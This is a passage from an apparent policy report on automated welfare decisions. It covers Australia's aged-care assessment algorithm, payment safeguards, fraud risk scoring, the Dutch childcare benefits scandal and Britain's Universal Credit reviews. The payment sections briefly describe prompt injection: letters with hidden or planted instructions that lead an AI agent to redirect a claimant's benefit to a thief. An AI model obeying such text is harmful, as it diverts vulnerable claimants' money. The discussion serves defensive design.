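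The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released officials' talking points for that change under freedom of information law. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, but they had to accept its result when recommending ongoing help at home. Officials also prepared for the question of how anyone would know that the algorithm was right once assessors lost their clinical judgement. They suggested citing data from more than 22,000 assessments and promising regular monitoring.

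*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, describes a Senate hearing at which Senator David Pocock asked what the official who signs off an assessment was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represented the person. She also said that the algorithm doesn't use assessors' free-text notes, which help with the support plan afterwards. So if an assessor writes down exactly why someone isn't safe alone, the note doesn't affect that person's funding.

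The department had reason to replace the old system. Greg Pugh, another official, told the senators that it gave people with similar needs vastly different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20–25% of home-care packages at level four, the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in need could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Because the budget is limited, approving more high-level packages in one region can also mean longer waits in another.

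Consistent results can still be wrong. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that the algorithm puts too much weight on physical ability at an early stage. Someone with dementia may count as independent because they are physically able to shower, even if they need supervision to do it safely. If the algorithm steers that person towards a low level of support before it considers cognition, every assessor in the country will get the same wrong result.

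Over three months in 2023, assessors in the large trial completed 22,002 assessments, which the department used to develop its classification system. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data, mainly for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It did not review whether the algorithm could replace the human decision-maker, so the trial doesn't settle that question. Taylor Fry also noted that assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, which is a weakness given the later complaints about dementia.

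A separate algorithm uses points to determine how long people wait. Living alone and having a cognitive impairment each add one point, and urgently needing home support adds two. A woman with dementia who lives alone and needs help urgently would have four points, one short of the "urgent" category. At the end of 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue were in that category, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care. In June 2026 the government gave people with motor neurone disease the full five points automatically. Other people whose circumstances don't fit the points still have to wait for another rule change.

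#### Complaints and reviews

Liao counts 989 requests for review by early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finished 606 of the 989. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People had withdrawn 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unexplained. The department changed or set aside the decision in 22% of finished cases, but in 59% of those where it ruled on the decision.

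Neither percentage shows how often the algorithm is wrong. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, but many frail people with bad results will never ask. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the industry body Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that the IAT combines 11 clinical tools, each with its own error rate, and that no studies show how well such combined assessments predict the services people later need.

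The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the public inquiry into Robodebt. The first was to explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a way to have them reviewed, and publish the rules and algorithms behind them. The second was to set up a watchdog for such decisions.

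The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. The email also acknowledged that the published rules left out the equations for complicating factors. The department released more information on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

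The department again cited its trials, along with more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations used earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong, so the findings are strong evidence of poor administration but only weak evidence about the tool's accuracy.

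#### Restoring some human judgement

Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed a bill to restore the override in July 2026, despite opposition from the governing Labor party. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors overturn a result they believe understates a person's needs or priority. The bill had not become law by October, when the Ombudsman recommended legislation to let officials replace results that are clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. A parliamentary committee also backed an override in November, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

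EconoTimes reports that the department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation. The government prefers a narrower option and expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

A wider override could bring back some of the old inconsistency, and it would also cost money if it only ever raised awards. But the IAT already asks assessors for a reason whenever they override a result, and the department planned to monitor how often they did so. If one office raised awards three times as often as similar offices, the department could review the reasons its assessors gave.

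Without an override, assessors who disagree with a result can only change the answers they entered. They should do so if an answer was wrong, but the lack of an override also tempts them to change accurate answers until the algorithm produces the level they think the person needs. The department would then be monitoring its algorithm with data that assessors had changed to get the result they wanted.

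### South Africa's monthly vetting

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant has a similar problem with facts from databases. The government introduced the grant in 2020 for adults with little or no income, and has since raised it from R350 to R370 a month. People apply online, and software compares their details with government databases and checks how much money enters their bank accounts. If more than R624 arrives in a month, the software can refuse the grant.

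Suppose a cousin repays an applicant R700. The bank record is accurate and the comparison with R624 is correct, but whether a repaid loan counts as income is a legal question. A system that counts deposits treats the repayment as income without anyone having considered that question.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. The court objected to the online-only application, the reliance on database and bank checks, and the broad definition of income. It also rejected a rule barring new evidence on appeal, under which someone refused because of an outdated record couldn't submit a newer one. The government sought leave to appeal, which normally suspends a court's order in South Africa.

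### Approving people automatically

The same kind of data matching can give people benefits they would otherwise miss. Louisiana did this in 2010, after a change in federal law let states use another programme's findings to enrol children in Medicaid. The state matched its SNAP records against its Medicaid rolls to find children who had food assistance but no health cover. It enrolled more than 10,000 of them in the first month without asking their parents for a Medicaid application. The families received a card and accepted the cover by using it. When the state later required parents to tick a box on the SNAP form first, enrolment by this route fell by more than half.

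Louisiana could do this safely because a SNAP record was good evidence that a child's family had a low enough income. Not finding one would have proved very little, because the family might never have applied or a clerk might have misspelled the child's name. Software can often confirm from a match that someone qualifies, but a failed match usually isn't enough to show that they don't.

Federal Medicaid rules reflect this difference. When a person's coverage comes up for renewal, the state must first try to renew it using data it can already get, such as wage records. If the data confirm that the person still qualifies, coverage continues without the person having to send anything. If the data don't confirm it, the state must ask for more information before it can end coverage.

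Wrong approvals and wrong refusals also harm different parties. If Louisiana enrolled a child whose family earned slightly too much, the state would pay for some health care it didn't owe and could correct the error at the next renewal. If software wrongly refuses a family, they may go without care, and they may believe the refusal and never appeal.

Automatic approvals can also harm claimants, since the agency may later make them repay an overpayment. Such approvals should use records that claimants and their helpers can't alter, to guard against forged letters and hidden instructions to the AI agent.

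People whose claims are approved can also get too little, as when an older Australian with dementia is given less home care than they need. An agency could reasonably let software approve a claim on its own when independent records confirm the facts, fixed rules determine the amount, and the award is no lower than the claimant's own account would justify. A person should decide any refusal or lower award, and should be able to consider information the form doesn't record and change the software's result.

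## Releasing payments and changing where they go

After an agency has approved a claim for the right amount, it can still pay the money twice, pay it late or send it to the wrong person. An AI agent with access to the payment system could release an amount the agency has already set, pay arrears or another one-off sum, change the account that receives the money, or stop a payment that is already on its way. These actions differ in who loses when one goes wrong and whether anyone can get the money back.

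### Who loses, and whether the money comes back

Releasing Rosa's regular $520 takes no judgement, so an agency gains little by giving the job to a language model. A mistake could delay her money or make the state pay her twice. In July 2020 a contractor in Pennsylvania made about $305 million in duplicate unemployment payments, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA and State Workforce Agencies Need to Do More* (2025), an audit of how states recover overpayments. The state knew who had the money and deducted the duplicates from their later claims, eventually writing off the last $11 million. It seems to have recovered most of the money, but from unemployed people who had done nothing wrong.

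Arrears are harder to check because they can't be compared with last month's payment. If Rosa's award was $100 a month too low for a year, the state owes her $1,200. She can ask for the rest if the agency pays her less than that. If it pays her more, the state bears the loss at first but may later require her to repay the excess. States do waive some of these debts. By June 2023 they had waived $10.9 billion of the $49.6 billion in non-fraudulent overpayments they had identified in pandemic unemployment programmes, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025).

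When a claimant's bank details are changed wrongly, her payment goes to someone else, even if the amount is correct. She goes without the money until the agency pays her again, and then the agency bears a loss too. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US retirement and disability benefits, told its inspector general that banks generally return misdirected money only while it is still in the account. The Washington Free Beacon's *Over $6 Million in Social Security Benefits Stolen From Bank Accounts* quotes that remark and reports that SSA never recovered $6.2 million of the $10.9 million sent to the wrong accounts.

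If an agency stops a payment in transit and releases it a week later, a family may go without food that week, and the late payment can't undo that. But if the payment was going to a thief, stopping it may be the last good chance to save the money. Money that nobody has withdrawn can remain recoverable for years. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes $720 million still sitting on unused prepaid cards from the pandemic. An agent could reasonably hold a suspicious transfer for a few hours while a person checks it, but a longer hold is an adverse action, even if the software labels it something else.

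### What fast payment cost in the pandemic

New unemployment claims in the US rose tenfold within three weeks in March 2020. Congress created temporary programmes to pay people quickly. One of them, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, at first let people certify their own eligibility without proving who they were or that they had ever worked.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in *Unemployment Insurance* that unemployment fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. The Department of Labor replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates" the fraud, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). In *Inspector General Anthony D'Esposito Testifies Before House Ways & Means* (2026), the department's Office of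 Inspector General puts the amount stolen lower, at more than $76 billion of the more than $888 billion paid, or nearly 9%.

Very little of the money has been recovered. States had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments by May 2023, according to GAO, and the inspector general's investigations had produced $2.2 billion in recoveries, restitution and forfeitures by March 2026. Even if those sums don't overlap, they total less than 5% of the lower estimate.

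California offers a rough test of whether weak identity checks were to blame, because one department ran both the temporary federal benefits and the state's regular programme. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) reports that officials suspected fraud in $18.7 billion of about $146 billion in federal benefits, or 13%, and in $1.3 billion of about $35 billion in state benefits, or 4%. The federal programme lacked basic safeguards that the state one had. The two programmes didn't serve the same workers, so the checks may not explain the whole gap. But the true gap may be wider, because officials counted people as frauds if they didn't answer a request to prove their identity, and the Legislative Analyst's Office thinks fraud in the state programme may have been as low as $100 million.

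### What slow payment cost in the same years

Unemployment offices are supposed to make a first payment within 21 days. About 7% of recipients waited longer in January 2020, about half in the summer of 2020, and 38% in June 2021, according to NECN. The federal standard is for 87% of payments to go out on time. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Unemployment Payments Weeks Late in Nearly Every State* (December 2020) reported that South Dakota sent 18.8% on time.

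In the spring of 2020, the Shift Project surveyed 2,561 people who had lost jobs at large shops, restaurants and similar employers. Its report, *Unemployed Without a Net*, found that only 27% had received any unemployment money. Among those who had applied and were still waiting, 26% had gone hungry in the previous month because they couldn't afford food, and 18% lived with someone who had gone without medical care because of the cost. People who had been paid were half as likely to go hungry. The researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram, and people who were paid sooner may have differed in ways the survey missed. Still, they compared applicants with similar jobs and families, and it would be surprising if going without income did not cause hunger.

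Slower payments don't necessarily mean less fraud. California delayed payments to roughly 5 million workers and still lost billions to fraud. A team sent in by the governor found that the department's anti-fraud measures held up everybody's payments without preventing fraud. An agency can stop a thief by checking who is claiming, but not by just leaving the claim in a queue for six weeks.

### Why bank details are the most exposed

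If a planted sentence gets an agent to understate Rosa's monthly income by $500, her benefit rises by $120 a month, and the extra money goes to Rosa. If it gets the agent to change the account that receives her benefit, the attacker collects her whole $520 benefit. SNAP pays onto a card, so the attacker would ask for a replacement card at a new address. Every check on eligibility and amount would still pass, because Rosa is entitled to $520 and the agency has paid that amount.

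The thief may not need to hide anything. People write to the agency when they change banks, and an agent could send Rosa's benefit to the thief just by doing what such a letter asks.

Human staff make this mistake too. Reports of stolen payments began soon after SSA let people change their bank details online in January 2013, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Unauthorized my Social Security Direct Deposit Changes Through May 2018* (2019). Until April 2025, callers to SSA's national phone line could also change their details by confirming some personal information. *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025), from the same office, estimates that unauthorised changes through that line diverted $2.2 million from about 1,197 people in the last three months of 2023, or roughly $1,850 each. SSA had not recovered about $2 million of it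 by April 2025. In the auditors' sample, 82 people had lost payments this way, and 19 of them, including two who had died, had still not received a replacement more than a year later.

The auditors couldn't tell whether staff had followed the rules in those cases, because SSA kept the recordings for only 60 days. Instead, they listened to 225 calls from October 2024 and found that staff had not properly verified 77 of the callers. None of those 77 calls involved a theft. Most people who ask for a new account are telling the truth, so a careless check can seem harmless for a long time.

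Political claims have obscured how rare these thefts are. SSA said in *Correcting the Record about Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) that about 40% of its direct deposit fraud involved a phone call to change bank details. According to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025), a government engineer then claimed on television that 40% of such calls came from fraudsters. The auditors' figures suggest the share was closer to one in 190, if late 2023 was as busy as October 2024, though they counted only thefts that fitted a particular pattern. An agency therefore has to detect a small number of thefts among many honest requests.

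Thieves can also choose the route with the weakest checks. When Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, people who phoned the welfare agency Centrelink had to confirm the account already on file before changing it, but people who logged in online did not. The Ombudsman's *Keeping myGov secure* (2024) recommended the same high standard for every route. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, has since added controls for changes to banking details, according to *Keeping people's information secure*. An agency that let an AI agent take account numbers from uploaded letters would open a new route, probably with the weakest checks of all.

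### Controls outside the agent

An agency can place limits in ordinary software between the agent and the payment system, so that they still hold if a letter fools the agent. The simplest limit is for that software to calculate each payment from the recorded award. The agent can then request Rosa's August payment but cannot enter an amount. This prevents invented and inflated sums and adds no delay, but the money can still go to the wrong account.

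Payment caps limit how often an agent can repeat an error. A cap of one regular payment per case for each benefit period would have blocked duplicates like Pennsylvania's without making anyone wait. A cap on an office's total daily payments limits the losses from faults that nobody foresaw. If an office normally pays out $1 million a day and sets the cap at $1.2 million, a malfunctioning agent can send out no more than $1.2 million before a person has to look. Claimants whose payments come up after the cap is reached may have to wait until the next day.

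#### Confirming a change and waiting before it takes effect

Before changing an account, the agency should ask the claimant to confirm through a phone number, email or postal address it already had. In October 2023 someone phoned SSA and changed both the bank account and the address of a woman in Nebraska. SSA then mailed its notice about the new account to the new address, in North Carolina, and a $1,084 payment was misdirected before she knew about the change. Rosa's request to have her notices sent to her sister's address is harmless, but a thief would start by asking for the same thing. When the agency seeks confirmation, it must therefore ignore contact details that changed in the past few weeks.

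A recipient can confirm a change of account by text message in minutes, while a letter and its reply take days. If the recipient doesn't answer, the old account should stay in place. People who have lost their phone or moved need another way to confirm, which can be a burden. SSA now requires callers to get a one-time code through their online account, according to *What to Know about Proving Your Identity* (2025), and those who can't may have to visit an office. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Nearly 2 Million More People Will Need to Visit Social Security Offices* reported that SSA expected this to cause nearly 2 million extra visits a year.

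A waiting period gives the real claimant time to object to a change of account, provided the agency has warned her. Her benefit keeps going to the old account during the wait, so most people lose nothing. The wait can hurt people whose old account has closed or who have just left a partner with access to it, so a staff member should be able to speed up the change for them. In 2025 the Social Security Administration cut its hold on online changes from 30 days to one business day, when it tightened its identity checks. A wait that short helps only if the agency sends the warning by text or email, because a letter would arrive too late.

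Delaying a new claim does much more harm than delaying a change of account, because a new claimant has no old account that can be paid in the meantime. In April 2025 SSA began holding benefit claims made by phone for three days to check them for fraud. Retirement claims slowed by 25%, and the checks found two claims out of more than 110,000 that were probably fraudulent, according to internal documents described by Government Executive. SSA changed the policy within weeks (Nextgov/FCW, *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, 2025). A former acting commissioner said the agency had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days, but that count also included online claims and changes to existing accounts. SSA's experience is a good reason not to delay every new claim, but it has little bearing on whether to delay a change of account.

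#### Second signatures and automatic halts

For arrears and one-off sums, the agency could require two people to approve anything above a threshold, say $1,000. A careless or corrupt employee could not then release the money alone, and an agent would have to mislead two people instead of one. Rosa's $1,200 would wait for the second signature, perhaps for a day, or much longer in an office with a backlog, but her regular $520 would not. The software should add up a month's one-off payments before comparing them with the threshold, or a thief could ask for $990 several times. A dollar threshold won't do much against stolen bank details, since thieves who use them mostly take ordinary monthly payments.

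An automatic halt is meant for patterns that no single case would reveal, such as 50 claimants switching to the same bank account in one afternoon. It can stop an attacker who keeps reusing wording that works. But honest claims can also surge, as they did in March 2020, when almost any alarm would have gone off just as millions of people needed money.

In December 2020 California hired a consultant to check nearly 10 million claims for suspicious signs. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the state stopped paying them without warning. More than half, about 600,000, proved legitimate, and those people went several weeks without benefits. The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that the state could have given everyone 30 days to prove their identity before stopping payments. But if the other 500,000 claims were all fraudulent and drew the state's average benefit of about $330 a week, another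 30 days would have cost roughly $700 million.

A narrower halt avoids much of this dilemma. The software could freeze new account changes and unusual one-off payments while regular benefits continue to go to accounts that haven't changed. A person should review the freeze the same day, because some of the people affected will have no other money coming in.

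## Choosing whom to investigate for fraud

No agency has the staff to investigate every claim for fraud, so each one needs a way to choose. It can pick claims at random, follow up tips from neighbours and former partners, or rank claims by risk score. An AI agent could not only score the claims but also open the files at the top of the list, search other databases and write to the claimants.

### How a risk score picks a claim

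To build a score, an agency takes past claims that its staff have checked and labels each one correct or incorrect. Software identifies features that were more common among the incorrect claims, such as irregular income or a recent change of address, and gives each feature a weight. When Rosa's claim comes in, the software combines the weights of its features into a score. Staff then either investigate every claim above a set score or work down from the highest-scoring claim until they run out of time. With the second method, they investigate people even in a month when nobody has cheated.

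Many incorrect claims are honest mistakes, so the model may learn to flag people with complicated lives instead of dishonest people. Rosa's irregular shifts would raise her score because people with irregular shifts often misreport their income, mostly by accident.

The model can also repeat bias in which claims the agency chose to check in the past. Suppose two towns have 10,000 claims each, and 5% are wrong in both. If staff check 1,000 claims in the first town and 200 in the second, they will find about 50 errors and 10 errors. If the agency counts unchecked claims as correct, the first town will look five times as error-prone in the model's training data. The agency would then use the model to send staff back there, and they would find more errors. An agency can avoid this by checking some claims at random and training the model on those.

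### Why most flagged claims are honest

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 others, or 6,500 in total. An official who reviews the flagged claims should expect to find no fraud in about three out of four.

The model is still useful, since a claim it flags is about 12 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average claim. But there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate among the honest claims produces a lot of false flags. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, 64% of the same model's flags would be right, compared with only 7% if 0.5% of claims were fraudulent. A supplier that tested the model on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent could truthfully report that 94% of the flags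 were right, so an agency needs to ask what share of the test claims were fraudulent.

In October 2026, a British minister put benefit fraud at 2.2% in a written answer to an MP (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The official rate measures money rather than the number of claims, but it suggests 2% is a reasonable figure for the example.

### What selection does to a claimant

Being selected for a fraud investigation can cost a claimant money, though officials often describe selection as a step before any decision. In *Risky business*, an article for the Child Poverty Action Group, Stevens reports that British claimants went without benefits for months after the welfare department flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP, Kate Osamor, had heard from 29 constituents whose payments the department had suspended.

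Selection can also affect how an official reads the file. If a pay stub is missing when Rosa renews her claim, a clerk will probably ask for it. An investigator who gets the same file because of a high fraud score may suspect that she is hiding something. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and a score is hard to check when it comes without reasons.

An agent could improve on this by giving a reason the official can check, such as a wage record that doesn't match a pay stub. But it could also put far more people under suspicion. A team that can investigate 100 claims a month has to leave most of the 6,500 flagged claims alone, whereas an agent could write to all 6,500 claimants in an afternoon, at almost no cost to the agency. If each of the 4,900 people wrongly flagged spent three hours finding papers and replying, that would take 14,700 hours in total.

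### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-documented case of risk scoring in welfare comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income families. Parents receive the money in advance, and the tax authority works out afterwards what it should have paid. From 2011 the government grew stricter about fraud, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authority went on to falsely accuse tens of thousands of parents. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

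#### How the model used nationality

The tax authority started using its risk classification model in 2013. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how it worked. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, to score each application from 0 to 1. Every month, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications to check by hand.

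One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Not having Dutch citizenship raised the score, though never enough to trigger a check without other indicators. The surviving records show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it dated back to 2013.

Two otherwise identical applicants would get different scores if only one of them was Dutch. This makes it hard to accept what the government told Amnesty, that considering citizenship didn't make nationality a risk factor.

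Nationality has some bearing on who qualifies, because foreigners must live in the country lawfully. But a German who had registered with a Dutch municipality met that condition, and the model still raised her score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said the tax authority could have used an indicator for lawful residence instead. It ruled that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it imposed a €2.75 million fine, according to Computable, a Dutch technology publication.

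In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator in writing that nationality played no part in selecting people for extra checks. The director of the benefits department did not correct this statement until April 2019. By then the tax authority had already stopped using nationality as an indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors.

#### What the reviewing official knew

The official who received a high-scoring application knew that the model had selected it but couldn't see which indicators had raised the score. They therefore couldn't tell whether to check the applicant's distance from the childcare centre or to disregard the score because it was based partly on nationality.

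Amnesty International says that selection immediately suspended a parent's benefit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a possible delay in paying the advance, usually with a request for documents. Either might leave a parent without the money for a childcare bill due that week. Amnesty also says that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

#### The all-or-nothing rule

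Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If any of their share was late or unpaid, or the contract was missing a signature, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid them.

Suppose a low-income family's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The state pays €9,600 and the parents owe €400, but they pay only €300. A proportionate rule might reclaim a few per cent of the benefit. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would have had to repay the full €9,600 because it was €100 short. A wealthy family with the same bill could have lost at most the roughly €3,330 it received, so the rule cost the poorest parents the most.

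The reviewing official could also label a parent a fraudster, however small the error. If that parent owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. According to Amnesty's account of the parliamentary inquiry, officials used this threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, so it had a reason to keep reclaiming money even when the evidence was poor.

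#### Victims and compensation

More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and officials had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a February 2026 letter to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). The government told the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that about 60% of the parents it recognised as victims had received the minimum of €30,000. The average payment was about €40,400 and the total was just over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

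Parents can also claim for further losses, such as a lost home or income. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, according to a letter from the minister responsible (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The government expects about 26,000 of these claims and aims to pay everyone by the end of 2027. Without a change to the process, this would have taken another 10 to 20 years.

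The number of victims is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Some parents had qualified because the tax authority couldn't show that it had written to them before stopping their benefit, and mailing records have since become available. The minister called the report incorrect and incomplete, because the records show that a standard letter went out but not how the parent replied. The government won't reopen the cases, so the number of victims will probably remain uncertain.

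#### How much of the harm came from the model

The model probably selected only a minority of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 7,200 between 2013 and 2018, and some must have contained real errors. The number selected could be higher, because the tax authority also said it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8. But the compensation scheme also covers years before the model existed.

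Officials selected many other parents themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they pulled the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Their analysis found no link between nationality and misuse of the benefit. A separate team targeted childcare businesses it suspected of organising fraud, and parents who used those businesses came under suspicion too. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families in one such case.

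The law and the courts caused much of the rest of the harm. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so a parent who appealed would usually have lost even with a sympathetic judge. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

If the recovery rule had been proportionate, most of the people the model wrongly selected would have faced some paperwork, a late payment and perhaps a small bill. The model would still have discriminated, because foreigners would have been checked more often than Dutch citizens with similar applications. Replacing the model with random selection would have removed that discrimination but not the ruinous debts.

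### Britain's test on Universal Credit

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that helps staff choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026). DWP says the model only helps with selection and staff will make every decision.

The model feeds into a programme called Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether a claimant is getting the right amount. A review can find an overpayment, an underpayment or possible fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). Millions of people will go through a review in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* by Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), who interviewed 22 claimants about their reviews.

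According to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, DWP was already using automation and data matching to find cases for these reviews and expected about 30% of the claims it reviewed to be incorrect. At that rate, a million reviews would include about 700,000 people whose claims were correct. The new model is worth using only if it does better than the existing methods.

In October 2026, about six weeks before news of the test, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved correct, and how the results differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The minister gave no numbers and said that DWP doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, since a Targeted Case Review isn't formally a fraud investigation, but using a model to choose whom to review can still lead to someone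 being investigated for fraud later.

#### Earlier findings of bias

Since 2021, DWP has scored requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans that cover new claimants' bills until their first regular payment. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, a system for detecting fraud in these requests discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning".

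In early 2024 DWP told Parliament that it had checked all its fraud models for bias and found nothing of concern. It added that case workers make all decisions on claims after considering the full circumstances, according to its reply as republished on the site Parallel Parliament. After the committee's criticism, DWP agreed to publish its analysis of bias, and it released its first fairness assessment of the advances model in July 2025.

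Having staff make the decisions doesn't fix biased selection. Suppose that, in the example of 100,000 claims, 10,000 of the honest claimants belong to a minority, and the model wrongly flags 15% of them. With the overall rate still at 5%, it would wrongly flag about 4% of the other honest claimants. Even if staff judged every file perfectly and no honest claimant lost money, honest members of the minority would face a fraud check nearly four times as often as other honest claimants.

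#### One claimant's reviews

A review that ends well can still do serious harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. DWP had known since 2018 that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. It began a review in August 2024, and the distress led her to attempt suicide. The review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, and a complaints body later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges.

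DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It started Jane's second review less than three months after the first, apologised, and restarted it in March 2026. That review ended on 20 May, and a third began on 12 November, again too soon. She says that when she phoned to complain, a helpline worker told her she was getting "free money". DWP has apologised and promised her no further reviews.

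It isn't public whether software selected Jane. But a score could easily cause the same repeated reviews, because a claimant's lodger, service charges or irregular hours will keep raising it even after staff have checked them. Simple software could prevent this by blocking any new review until six months after the last one.

### When scoring is fairer than the alternatives

DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) makes a reasonable case for scoring advance requests by fraud risk. The department can't ignore fraud, and checking everyone thoroughly before paying an advance would add steps for every honest claimant. A model lets staff concentrate on the riskiest requests.

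To find the same 1,600 fraudulent claims by random selection, an agency would have to check about 80,000 claims, of which 78,400 would involve no fraud. With the score, it checks 4,900 claims that involve no fraud. Tips may find fraud more efficiently than random checks, but they expose claimants to hostile neighbours and former partners. An agent that reads tips would also take in untrusted text, possibly from someone who wants to harm the claimant.

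Scoring loses much of this advantage if being selected by score does more harm than being selected at random. Suppose a random check takes 20 minutes on the phone, while a high score stops someone's benefit for two months. Random checks would take up about 26,000 hours of honest claimants' time, while scoring would leave 4,900 honest claimants without income for two months. Many people would reasonably prefer the random checks. An agency that uses scores should therefore normally keep paying people while it checks them.

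The agency also has to know that its model beats random selection and doesn't wrongly flag some groups much more than others. Each year, it could add a few thousand randomly chosen claims to those its investigators review, without marking which ones the model had picked. The agency could use the results to see how much fraud the model misses and to train the next version on fairer data. Investigators would also have less reason to assume that every file was suspicious. However, staff would spend some time on claims that nobody has any reason to doubt.

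Finally, a high score shouldn't count as evidence against the claimant. If the score is the only reason to suspect Rosa, the investigator should be able to close her file without having to justify overriding the software. An agent could safely do some of this work alone, for example by finding that back pay explains her August wages and taking her off the list. If the agent can't explain the discrepancy in her wages, a person should examine it before the agency opens an investigation or asks Rosa to defend herself.

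## Raising debts and penalties automatically

If the income Rosa reported differs from her employer's records, the agency may have overpaid her. But the two records may also cover different dates, or someone may have entered a figure twice. Until the agency finds out which, it doesn't know whether she owes anything. Australia's Robodebt scheme skipped that step for hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. Michigan's unemployment agency also skipped it, and accused people of fraud.

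### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office recorded only the total each employer had paid a person over the year. Software at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared that total with the sum of the fortnightly reports. If the two didn't match, the department wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online.

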